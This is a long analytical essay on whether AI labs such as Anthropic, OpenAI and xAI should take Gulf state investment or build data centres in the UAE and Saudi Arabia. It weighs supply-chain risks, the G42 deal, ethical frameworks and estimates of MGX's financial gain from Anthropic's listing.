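The AI supply chain consists of the chips, data centres and model weights needed to build and run AI. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. A passive investment carries a financial return but no board seat, no special access to the technology and little or no vote. Amodei's argument depends on selling shares being less dangerous than handing over chips.

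According to WIRED, Amodei reasoned that AI is likely to be the most powerful technology in the world, so authoritarian governments could use the supply chain to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. He therefore opposed both large training clusters in the Middle East and sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Any Gulf investment in Anthropic, by contrast, would be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial". Anthropic's spokesman took a similar position in public, telling WIRED that the company wanted the supply chain for frontier models to be on American soil and also believed AI could serve the Middle East commercially.

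Location matters because, in a crisis, Abu Dhabi's government could seize a data centre there, cut off its power or send people in to copy the weights, whoever owns the chips. A lab that trained its models there could do little to stop it. A shareholder with 1% of Anthropic has no such power and can only sell its shares or complain.

Perhaps the best reason to treat money and chips differently is that the Gulf states already have plenty of money but need Washington's permission to buy large numbers of advanced American chips. A few billion dollars in profit changes little for them, while a big shipment of chips gives them something they could not otherwise get. This reason gets weaker as Washington lets them buy more chips, because they can then turn money into computing power more easily.

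Money can also buy parts of the supply chain outside the Gulf. In October 2025 MGX joined a group of investors that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for about $40 billion. Varghese reports that the purchase has since gone through and that the buyers have committed another $5 billion to expand the business. MGX, which owns part of three frontier labs, therefore also owns part of the data centers where companies like them run their models. According to Fitzgerald, it plans to put up to 80% of its portfolio into US projects.

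This blurs Amodei's distinction but probably doesn't ruin it. A data centre in Texas is under American law, and American police would respond if its owner tried to remove the chips. Which government has physical control matters most. If the distinction is drawn that way, a Gulf fund's stake in a data centre in the United States is on the safer side, and a data centre in Abu Dhabi is on the dangerous side even if an American company owns all of it.

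### The costs he admits

The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes Amodei conceding that Gulf investment would "enrich dictators", which he called "a real downside". He answered that a rule against any bad person ever gaining from what Anthropic achieves would be "a pretty difficult principle" for a company to follow. He also expected accusations of hypocrisy, which he treated as a "Comms Headache".

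He took the risk of influence more seriously. An investor who might invest in the next round has what Amodei called "some soft power", because a company hoping for that money will find it harder to say no. He worried that Anthropic might have to agree to other things, such as data centres in the region, to raise the largest possible sums. His rule was to find out how much Anthropic could raise without such concessions, which he thought would still be many billions, and to refuse if investors asked for them.

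The rule is a sensible response to an investor who makes demands, but it does little about soft power, which works largely without them. A lab might keep quiet about political prisoners because it hopes for another investment, even though nobody has made a demand it could refuse. Anthropic could have guarded against this by publishing a list of the conditions it would reject, or by capping the share of any funding round that could come from one government. Amodei proposed neither in the published extracts.

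Some evidence suggests that Anthropic will stand firm when a powerful customer pressures it. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk, which restricts military contractors from doing business with it. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said Anthropic had accepted 98% or 99% of the uses the Pentagon wanted and refused two, domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The interviewer replied that the Pentagon said it had agreed to both restrictions in principle, so the two sides disagreed about what the dispute was about. Still, Anthropic accepted a serious penalty. But the pressure was open and hostile, which makes it a different test from a friendly investor who never mentions the next funding round.

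Amodei also worried about standards across the industry. He wrote that without a central authority to stop them, companies compete by "getting deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East". He thought one company couldn't end this race by staying out, and he was probably right, since OpenAI already had MGX as an investor. But Anthropic was the lab best placed to show that a company could reach the frontier without choosing Gulf governments as investors. Once it had raised money from them too, a more cautious newcomer would find it harder to persuade its own board to refuse.

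Selling Claude to Gulf customers was a separate matter. According to Tangermann in *So Much for Ethical AI*, Amodei called it a "pure positive" as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with Claude.

### Where the argument would stop

Amodei's one firm limit is that Anthropic shouldn't hand over the supply chain. He sets no limit on how much money Anthropic can take, how much of the company Gulf governments can own in total, or how bad a government can be before Anthropic turns it away. A 1% stake and a non-voting 20% stake would both count as "purely financial".

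"Less objectionable" is also a weak limit, because it depends on what other labs do. If other labs usually train their largest models in Abu Dhabi, a lab can be less objectionable by training only small ones there. Anthropic accepted money on the reasoning that everyone else was doing it and that Anthropic was at a disadvantage. The same reasoning could later lead it to accept data centres. Amodei would have to answer that data centres are too dangerous whatever competitors do. He seems to believe this, but he never says how large a disadvantage Anthropic should accept to avoid them.

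The argument also doesn't explain Anthropic's choice of countries. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund is one of the largest in the world, and a passive Saudi stake would transfer no more technology than a Qatari one. If the argument justifies taking money from the UAE and Qatar, it also justifies taking it from Saudi Arabia. Amodei could add that the Saudis would insist on data centres in return, or that Anthropic's 2024 security concerns still apply. Either might be true, but he would need separate evidence for it.

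China is a harder case for him. The supply chain argument rules out selling it chips, but a Chinese state fund with 1% of Anthropic, no vote and no access to the models would be as passive an investor as QIA. US regulators would almost certainly stop such an investment, but that leaves open whether Anthropic should want the money. The most natural reason to refuse is that China is a military rival of the United States with frontier ambitions of its own, while the UAE and Qatar are American partners. In the CBS interview, Amodei spoke of defending the country from "autocratic adversaries like China and like Russia", and the word "adversaries" distinguishes those countries from the Gulf states.

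He may therefore be using two tests. Under these, no authoritarian government should get the supply chain, friendly or not, but only adversaries are ruled out as shareholders. This is coherent, since the supply chain is more dangerous to hand over than shares. But it means that whether Anthropic accepts a government's money depends on that government's relations with Washington, and hardly at all on how it treats its own people.

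### Dirty hands

Amodei wrote with regret, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are." Philosophers have written a good deal about people who regret what they have decided to do, and much of it goes back to Michael Walzer's 1973 essay *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands*.

One of Walzer's examples is a decent man running for office, whose supporters have good reasons to want him to win. To win, he has to promise school construction contracts to a dishonest ward boss who controls votes. In a harsher example, a new leader orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs will go off in the city's apartment buildings. Walzer thinks both men may be right to act as they do and that both have still done wrong. The rules against corruption and torture still apply to people with good reason to break them. He suggests that voters should want a candidate who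 makes the deal and feels guilty about it.

Anthropic's position is much like that of a political candidate who believes it matters that he beats his opponent, but who needs help from someone he shouldn't want to help. The candidate gets votes by promising school contracts in return. Amodei wants a better deal, in which Anthropic gets the money without granting any favors.

But Amodei says that no business could easily follow the rule, and he treats the enrichment of dictators as a downside of a justified decision. He expresses regret, but not guilt over breaking a rule that still applies. That attitude is right if selling a few shares to MGX isn't wrong. If the sale makes a lab even slightly complicit in what the Emirati government does, as Lepora and Goodin's formula suggests, then by Walzer's standard Amodei should have told his staff that Anthropic was about to do something wrong, and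 why it should do it anyway.

Walzer also doubts that private anguish is enough. He considers Machiavelli's prince, who learns how not to be good and is untroubled by it, and Max Weber's politician, who suffers inwardly. He prefers the assassins in a play by Albert Camus because other people can see that they are punished. They kill an official of a tyrannical state and accept execution for it. Walzer admits that there is usually nobody to punish politicians.

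A company that takes the money can publicly accept consequences more proportionate than execution. It could publish how much it took and on what terms, and let customers and employees react. The public learned of Anthropic's admission only because someone leaked it. There is also reason to be a little more suspicious of Anthropic than of Walzer's candidate. A politician at least claims to act on behalf of others, while Anthropic's founders and employees own shares that become more valuable if the company stays at the frontier.

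### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic announced QIA's investment on 2 September 2025, about six weeks after the leak. Two days later it tightened its rules on who may use Claude. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that its terms already barred use in certain countries, including China, but that Chinese companies were getting round this through subsidiaries elsewhere. The new rule bars any organisation subject to control from an unsupported country, wherever it operates. That includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. The Decoder reports that the rule also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea.

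Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) describes the rule as the first limit a US AI company had placed on sales to Chinese-owned firms. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that it would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That was a few per cent of its revenue for the year.

The rule covers customers and doesn't limit who can own Anthropic. It is still consistent with the memo, because it treats control as the danger, and QIA's and MGX's stakes fall far short of control. Anthropic's reasons for the rule are harder to reconcile with its Gulf business. It argued that companies under the control of "authoritarian regions like China" may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what their employees want. That description fits G42 fairly well, since its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.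 But the rule doesn't apply to G42, because Anthropic permits the use of Claude in the UAE.

G42 may be a customer. The Intercept examined DNS data, the public records that link website names to numerical addresses, and found that G42 and MGX had configured their servers so that staff could use Anthropic's tools. Such records suggest that someone set up access, but not how many people use Claude or what they use it for. An investment firm like MGX might use it to summarise company accounts. Anthropic's usage policy would forbid G42 from using Claude to spy on dissidents, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic enforces that rule there.

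Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any limits on what the investors may ask for or receive. The promise that Gulf stakes would be "purely financial" comes from the leaked message, and Anthropic declined to comment when The Intercept asked about MGX in 2026. Modest evidence suggests that Anthropic kept the promise. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026) reports that Spark Capital is the only venture firm known to have a director on Anthropic's board. No public report shows a Gulf fund holding a seat.

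QIA and MGX both invested again in later rounds, the pattern Amodei had associated with soft power. Fitzgerald also names the Abu Dhabi Investment Council, another of the emirate's state investors, among Anthropic's major backers.

Anthropic seems to have kept to the memo on data centres. There is no public sign that it has built or rented any in the Gulf, even as its spending on computing grew enormously and OpenAI went ahead with data centres in Abu Dhabi. This is the best evidence that Amodei took the distinction seriously, because Anthropic was short of computing capacity and could have used the Gulf's.

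The distinction may get harder to apply as state investors start to pay for data centres as well as shares. In August 2026 Anthropic formed a partnership with Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, a Singaporean state fund, to build data centres. Singapore is not one of the governments Amodei was worried about, and helping to pay for a data centre in the United States gives GIC no power to seize it. But the published extracts do not clearly rule out the same arrangement with MGX, which already owns American data centres and probably wants to build more.

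## The case for full partnership

Amodei wanted the Gulf's money without building data centres there. OpenAI and the Trump administration want both, and they see the data centres as a reason to make the deal. They argue that a country whose ministries and companies run on American chips and models will be slow to switch to Chinese ones.

### What the partners say

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps foreign governments build data centres and adopt its products. The company offered the programme to countries "that would prefer to build on democratic AI rails", as an alternative to AI that authoritarian governments would use to consolidate power. OpenAI says democratic AI includes preventing governments from using AI "to amass control".

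The programme's first partner was the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a computing cluster in Abu Dhabi that could serve everyone within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population, and a plan to make ChatGPT available throughout the country. The UAE would also invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project in the United States. Rod Solaimani, who leads OpenAI's policy work in the region, later said the talks began in 2023 with the question of whether there would be enough chips and energy to meet demand, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM (*UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress*, 2026).

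American officials who make this case talk mostly about China. In May 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, defended new chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. "If we reject them, we're going to drive them into the arms of China," he said, according to Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*. He also wanted the Gulf states to be "the piggy bank for US AI", and said the deals required them to invest at least as much in the United States as they spent at home.

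The Emiratis present themselves as having chosen a side. "We are not hedging," their ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN talks more about size, with plans for about 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). In Fast Company's less flattering account (2025), both countries' rulers want income and influence after oil and hope to get them by routing the world's data through the Gulf.

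xAI doesn't appear to have published any justification. It has announced deals with HUMAIN, but no argument for why a frontier lab should build in Saudi Arabia or accept the kingdom as a shareholder.

### The bargain with G42

Washington decides who can import advanced American chips, and the Gulf states want a great many of them. So Washington can set conditions, and a company that meets them gets its licences. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report, says that under the 2025 deal the UAE got access to Nvidia's chips and other advanced technology, and in return agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres. MGX was already one of Stargate's four initial equity funders.

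G42 had tried the exchange first. In 2023 the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to find out whether the company could be trusted, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that The Jerusalem Post summarises. American officials worried about G42's Chinese business partners and its Chinese telecoms equipment. Gannon gradually became the person through whom the Emiratis learned what Washington expected them to change. G42 cut back its Chinese ties, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. (The money went the opposite way from MGX's investments in the labs, since here an American company bought part of an Emirati one.)

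The investment came with what Microsoft (2024) called a "binding agreement", which the two companies drew up in consultation with both governments. It commits them to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and checks on customers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The Biden White House approved, mainly because G42 had worked closely with Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Silicon UK's *White House Says Microsoft's G42 AI Deal 'Positive' As It Ousted Huawei* quotes Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, on that relationship: "we have an interest in changing that picture".

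The best public evidence on whether G42 kept its side of the deal comes from *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. The report draws on a visit to the UAE in late 2024. The Emirati embassy helped arrange some of the meetings, so its account is not entirely independent. G42 said it had sold its stakes in three Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. One G42 representative admitted that much of the hardware had already lost a good deal of its value. Microsoft officials said their own staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment.

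CSIS also cites reports that the Microsoft deal forbids G42 from using Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance and requires G42 to get Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries. CSIS toured a data centre and found no reason to dispute the companies' claim that its security matched normal American commercial standards, but doubted whether those standards would be enough against a foreign intelligence service.

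Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the Chinese stakes had been sold to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company, which Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. CSIS calls this "more of a reorganization than true divestment". Other Emirati companies largely kept their ties to Chinese companies. The state telecoms company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024, covering data centres and other areas. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that the UAE's TAMM platform for government services runs on the cloud of Tencent, another Chinese company.

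In 2025 the Financial Times reported that, according to US intelligence from 2022, G42 had given Huawei technology that China then used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. G42 called the claims "false and defamatory", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). FDD (2025), a think tank hawkish on China, calls the report unconfirmed. If the report is true, the Biden administration encouraged Microsoft to invest in G42 about two years after US intelligence had learned of a serious breach. A defender of the deal could say it was meant to end this kind of behaviour.

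G42 seems to have done most of what Washington asked of it. There is much less evidence that the UAE as a whole has separated its AI from China's, and one of its senior strategists told CSIS that a complete break with China was "anathema".

### Permission to import chips

The US government approves chip exports in stages, which helps it keep its leverage. Microsoft measures the chips it has been allowed to export by their equivalent in A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020. Licences from the Biden administration let the company bring the equivalent of 21,500 A100s into the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400, as far fewer but much faster GB300 chips.

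These chips were for an American company's data centres. Smith described the approval as a "first step" towards access for Emirati companies, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*. The next step came soon afterwards, in November 2025, when the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements.

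In May 2025 the administration was considering much larger exports to the UAE, of more than a million advanced chips, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025). Axios also pointed out that the companies had said little about who could use the chips or for what.

### What exists so far

Announcements from the Gulf tend to mix projects that are operating, under construction and only proposed. For example, Stargate UAE is the first phase of the UAE-US AI Campus, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), but people often treat the two as one project. Khazna, the G42 company building the site, described its progress in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). The table shows the status in autumn 2026.

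| Project | Who builds and runs it | Planned capacity | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus | G42 leads, with American partners | 5 GW | Only the first phase has started |
| Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase | G42 builds, OpenAI and Oracle operate | 1 GW | Two 100 MW buildings enclosed by August; both due to open in 2026 |
| HUMAIN–xAI data centre, Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN and xAI | 500 MW | Announced in November 2025; no reported opening |
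| HUMAIN's latest order from Nvidia | HUMAIN | 84 MW | 14 MW due to start in late 2026; the rest from mid-2027, without final agreements |

HUMAIN's order covers about 27,000 chips. At the same power per chip, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would power roughly 60,000 to 85,000 chips, depending on the chip model, and the full campus would power 25 times as many.

Abu Dhabi can offer speed as well as money. A new data centre in the United States may wait years for a grid connection, while the Emirati state plans the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. But the UAE doesn't have spare electricity either. The National calculates that the full campus would use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now, so the state has to build new plants.

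Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. OpenAI has talked about reaching half the world's population. The partners don't appear to have published rules on which agencies may use it, or who gets priority when capacity is short.

xAI's agreement in Saudi Arabia combines all the elements of partnership. In November 2025, xAI and HUMAIN announced the 500-megawatt data centre and the deployment of Grok across the kingdom, and HUMAIN invested in xAI a few months later. HUMAIN, which Crown Prince Mohammed chairs, would therefore be xAI's landlord, distributor and shareholder. HUMAIN's latest Nvidia order includes 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, which may or may not be xAI.

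OpenAI's relationship with Abu Dhabi has gone furthest. On 2 November 2026 Sam Altman met the emirate's crown prince, and OpenAI signed four agreements there, which Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) describes:

- ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's models across its operations.
- Mubadala will use them to analyse investments.
- The Abu Dhabi government will convert some of its regulations into a form that AI can read, so that AI can help officials check applications for permits and certificates.
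- Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will promote OpenAI's products to the UAE's government, businesses and schools for five years.

The government project supposedly moves Abu Dhabi towards becoming the world's first "fully AI-native government". So far there is one pilot, which concerns food imports and leaves final decisions to officials, according to The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. The Business Times' *OpenAI’s Altman travels to UAE to sign energy, investment deals* reports that OpenAI signed the agreements while seeking billions of dollars from the UAE's state-backed investors.

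### Would the Gulf really turn to China?

Sacks's argument depends on China being a real alternative supplier, and in 2025 it was a poor one. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argued that China had an acute shortage of AI chips and couldn't make more, so every chip it sold to the Gulf would leave one fewer for its own labs. CSIS assessed China's production similarly. If that is right, Washington could have asked for much more than it did with little risk of losing its customers.

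The threat to turn to China was credible. Emirati officials told CSIS that they were willing to break with China in AI mainly because they thought American technology was better. One said the country had to get advanced technology from somewhere. Meanwhile, Huawei was telling them that slow American licensing proved the United States was unreliable. The United States had already lost a similar contest some years earlier, when the UAE chose Chinese equipment for its 5G networks.

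Microsoft told CSIS that its chips could "lock" the UAE into American technology, because switching later would cost too much. That would make early deals very valuable. CSIS was rightly sceptical, because Anthropic already ran its models on several companies' clouds and G42 said it wanted to make its services work on many kinds of chips. If switching is fairly easy, the UAE will stay with American suppliers only as long as they are ahead.

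The argument also supports less than its proponents want. It gives the United States a reason to sell the Gulf some chips on strict terms, but it doesn't establish how many. CSIS, after hearing the case at length, recommended supporting Microsoft's projects while remaining cautious about the UAE's broader ambitions. The argument doesn't show that a frontier lab should accept Gulf shareholders either. The Emiratis wanted chips, and Microsoft supplied them without selling Abu Dhabi a stake in the company. Investment is part of the case only because Sacks wanted the Gulf's money for American data centres, a benefit unrelated to keeping Huawei out.

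### Seizure, attack and surveillance

Like Amodei, critics of the data centres worry most that a government could seize what is on its soil. According to Khaleej Times, the Abu Dhabi pilot uses OpenAI's models on chips inside the UAE, so some of OpenAI's weights are presumably there already, perhaps in encrypted form. Anthropic's may be too, since Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it was using its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from several companies, including Anthropic. Microsoft may only have meant that customers in the UAE can reach Claude through its services while the model runs elsewhere. But if Claude runs on those chips, Anthropic's refusal to build in the Gulf protects its weights less than Amodei intended.

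The usual reply is that seizing an American data centre would be foolish, because the chips age quickly and Washington would never license more. That prospect would strongly deter a ruler who expects AI to improve slowly and wants to buy chips for decades, but it would be a weaker deterrent for one who expects a sudden leap. A foreign official told CSIS that Sheikh Tahnoon believes AI will soon be able to do any human job and that this will revolutionise national security. Someone who believes that might value one decisive year of computing power more than all the later shipments.

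A loyal host can also lose the technology by accident. In Riyadh in May 2025, Sacks said there was "not a risk" of it reaching the wrong hands through "a friend like Saudi Arabia". The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University replied that transfers needn't be intentional, because advanced AI in the Gulf will attract hostile states' spies. About a week after his Riyadh remark, Sacks told Fox Business that Chinese access through the Gulf was "certainly a concern", but that the deals had extensive security requirements. *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026) reported that by March 2026 he was dismissing the claim that every chip sold to the UAE would end up in China. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has diverted the licensed chips. Still, as CSIS points out, people can use chips remotely, so a customer in China could use one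 in Abu Dhabi.

The war with Iran has added a danger that was mostly absent from the 2025 debate. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map of the site. By September, according to Reuters' sources, Emirati officials were revising the plan for the campus and would probably spread it over several locations, put some of it underground and give it air defences. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Spreading out the campus would make its computing power harder to destroy, but also more expensive and less useful for training large models, because chips that train together work best side by side.

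Defenders of partnership have a better reply on repression than critics usually allow. Abu Dhabi could monitor its citizens without American chips, and Huawei is unlikely to write a ban on surveillance into a contract. If Microsoft runs the data centre and the ban is real, it can refuse to allow surveillance there. But nobody outside can check whether the ban is real. CSIS notes that DarkMatter, an Emirati company behind years of hacking and mass surveillance of journalists and activists, dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and that G42 reportedly absorbed much of it. A surveillance ban in a contract with G42 therefore depends heavily on people who have a motive to break it.

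OpenAI's position is harder to judge because its contracts aren't public. Checking food import permits is harmless, but the five-year agreement covers government in general, and it isn't clear from the announcements whether that includes the police or the security services. Reuters' sources also said that officials were considering data centres inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Computing power inside the country is harder to withdraw. OpenAI can cut off a foreign ministry that uses servers in Texas, but it may need the government's cooperation if the servers are in Abu Dhabi.

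### Whether partnership changes the governments

There is little sign that partnership makes the Gulf states freer. If it did, that would answer most of the moral objections. In July 2024, three months after Microsoft invested in G42, the Emirati court sentenced the defendants in the mass trial, and all three Gulf states were still in the lowest categories of the 2025 ratings. This is weak evidence, since two years is a short time for a monarchy to change and nobody knows what the UAE would have done without the deal. But Western companies have done business in the Gulf for decades, which is a much longer test, and hereditary rulers still govern all three countries.

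Most defenders of partnership can reply that they never promised liberalisation. Sacks promised that the Gulf would buy American, and the Biden officials promised that G42 would remove Huawei's equipment, which it did. OpenAI comes closest to promising liberalisation, because it says its programme spreads democratic AI, but its announcement of Stargate UAE includes no political conditions.

The G42 deal suggests that conditions can work when Washington cares enough to set them. G42 scrapped expensive hardware because it wanted American chips. The known conditions concern security and China. The further conditions proposed in Lawfare are similar: replacing Chinese cloud services, cutting Chinese suppliers and directing more Gulf investment towards American technology. Releasing a political prisoner would cost the UAE much less than the hardware did, but none of the published terms requires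 it to do so.

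## Who benefits, and whether that should decide the matter

Few critics believe a company could make sure that no bad person ever benefits from its success, and Amodei was right that it hardly can. Most critics hold weaker principles, some of which a business can follow fairly easily.

### Four rules about benefit

At least four different rules can pass for the one Amodei rejected:

- No gain: no wrongdoer may benefit from the lab's success at all. This is the version in Amodei's memo.
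- No added gain: the lab may not give a wrongdoer a benefit he would otherwise have lacked.
- No added power: the lab may not make a wrongdoer better able to do wrong.
- No respectability: the lab may not make a wrongdoer look more respectable than he is.

The table applies them to a customer, a supplier, a holder of listed shares and a state investor.

| Case | No gain | No added gain | No added power | No respectability |
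|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster pays for Claude and plans a holiday with it | Broken | Barely broken, since another chatbot would do | Kept | Kept |
| A builder who cheats his workers puts up the lab's offices | Broken | Broken, if he had no other work | Broken, if the job lets him cheat more workers | Kept, unless the lab praises him |
| A corrupt official buys the lab's shares on the Nasdaq | Broken | Kept, since another shareholder sold them | Kept | Kept |
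| MGX buys new shares in a funding round | Broken | Broken, by an uncertain amount | Hardly broken by the money alone | Broken, at least a little |

A lab breaks the no-gain rule in every row of the table, even when one outside investor buys its shares from another. Amodei called the rule difficult, but a listed company cannot follow it.

His remark doesn't count against the other three rules, because companies already follow rules like them. Banks turn away money launderers. Anthropic gave up a few per cent of its revenue when it stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies, and Amodei's opposition to data centres in the Gulf amounts to the no-added-power rule. In the published extracts of his memo, he doesn't discuss whether investing in Anthropic makes a government look better. The "Comms Headache" he expected was about Anthropic's own reputation.

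People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the no-added-gain rule. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross imagined two worlds with the same amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other the reverse is true. Almost everyone prefers the world where the virtuous are happy, so Ross concluded that it is good in itself for people to get what they deserve. If Ross is right, a dictator's profit is bad even if he never spends it, whereas a utilitarian would say that only what he does with it matters.

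Ross's view seems plausible for a man who keeps the money himself. It fits a state fund less well, because Abu Dhabi also pays for schools and hospitals, and the pupils and patients haven't done anything wrong. Amodei treated the enrichment of dictators as a real harm to weigh against other things, which seems about right for this rule, but it means that the size of the harm matters.

### How large MGX's gain is

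MGX's spokesperson put its gain at roughly $20 billion at the closing price on 19 November 2026, which was $97.17 a share. The gain is unrealised, meaning that MGX would have to sell the shares to collect it. It works out as follows:

gain = (number of shares × share price) − what MGX paid

MGX has not published the number of shares or their cost, but either can be calculated from the other. If the shares cost $5 billion, the stake was worth $25 billion that day, so MGX owned about 257 million shares. The price closed at $88.91 the next day, according to Zinner. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* reports that it fell to $81.91 on 24 November, and UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut* reports that it recovered to $121.04 on 3 December. The table shows the gain on each date for three possible costs, assuming that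 MGX neither bought nor sold shares in between.

| Date | Share price | Gain if the shares cost $2bn | Gain if they cost $5bn | Gain if they cost $10bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | $20.0bn | $20.0bn | $20.0bn |
| 20 November | $88.91 | $18.1bn | $17.9bn | $17.4bn |
| 24 November | $81.91 | $16.5bn | $16.1bn | $15.3bn |
| 3 December | $121.04 | $25.4bn | $26.1bn | $27.4bn |

Regardless of what it paid, MGX lost about $2 billion on paper in one day, and it was probably more than $25 billion ahead two weeks after the listing.

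### How much of the gain Anthropic gave it

MGX probably made most of this money on shares it owned before it joined Anthropic's February round, though the evidence is indirect. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page on a marketplace for private shares, lists a price of $259.14 a share in February and $589.01 in May. The price in November's offering was only $83, although the company had become more valuable, so Anthropic must have split its shares. The valuations suggest about ten new shares for each old one. On that basis, a dollar invested in February was worth about $3.75 by 19 November, and a dollar invested in May about $1.65.

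Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to invest "hundreds of millions of dollars" in the February round. Even a $900 million investment would have gained only about $2.5 billion. To make the remaining $17.5 billion on shares from the May round, MGX would have needed to invest about $27 billion, or about two-fifths of the round, and it wasn't a co-lead. So unless MGX invested several billion more in February than Bloomberg's sources expected, it must already have had a large stake. The Emirati state news agency's report, *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s first board meeting of 2026*, does call the February purchase a "follow-on investment".

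MGX doesn't appear to have said where the earlier shares came from. They may have come from ATIC, the company linked to Mubadala. Data Center Dynamics reported that ATIC bought 16,664,167 shares from FTX's estate for $500 million in 2024. After a ten-for-one split, those shares would have been worth about $16.2 billion on 19 November, a gain of $15.7 billion. Mubadala co-founded MGX, so ATIC could have passed the shares on to it. If it did, more than three-quarters of MGX's gain came from shares that Anthropic didn't sell. The figures fit this explanation fairly well, but no public document confirms it.

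This matters for the no-added-gain rule because Anthropic is responsible only for the difference it made. Suppose MGX does own the old FTX shares. If Anthropic had refused to sell it more shares in 2026, MGX would still have gained $15.7 billion. The other $4.3 billion of its gain would have come from perhaps $4 billion of new purchases, money MGX could have invested elsewhere. For example, MGX also invested in SpaceX, which went public in June at $1.77 trillion and was worth about $1.95 trillion when Anthropic listed, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. At that rate of return, $4 billion would have earned about $400 million, so Anthropic's willingness to sell added a little under $4 billion to MGX's gain.

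The estimate is much higher if MGX bought all its shares from Anthropic at February's price. MGX would have needed to invest about $7.3 billion to gain $20 billion, and the same money in SpaceX would have earned only about $700 million. Anthropic would then have given MGX over $19 billion that it wouldn't otherwise have had. Bloomberg's report makes this unlikely, but MGX could settle this by publishing what it paid and when.

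Both estimates also rely on hindsight, because nobody knew in February that Anthropic's shares would nearly quadruple. If the price was fair, MGX got a risky investment worth about what it paid, and the later gain was luck. But Anthropic had more willing buyers than it needed, so the price was probably somewhat low and letting MGX invest was probably a small favour. Anthropic had first planned to raise $10 billion and then doubled the target, partly because of "excess" interest from investors, according to ServerNews' *MGX из ОАЭ готова вложить сотни миллионов долларов в Anthropic* (2026), which relays Bloomberg.

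Other investors in the queue would probably have bought MGX's shares instead. Sequoia, an American venture firm, put in $3 billion for about 1% of Anthropic, and Iconiq, another American investor, put in more than $6 billion, according to The Business Times. Either might have wanted more. In November investors ordered seven times as many shares as Anthropic was selling, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic shares slip 5% after record $107.3 billion IPO*. If Anthropic had turned MGX away, most of MGX's profit would have gone to American investment firms and the people whose money they manage, and some to Singapore and Qatar. A critic can reasonably prefer that, but the improvement would have been modest because Qatar's rulers are also unelected.

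### What $20 billion adds to a rich state

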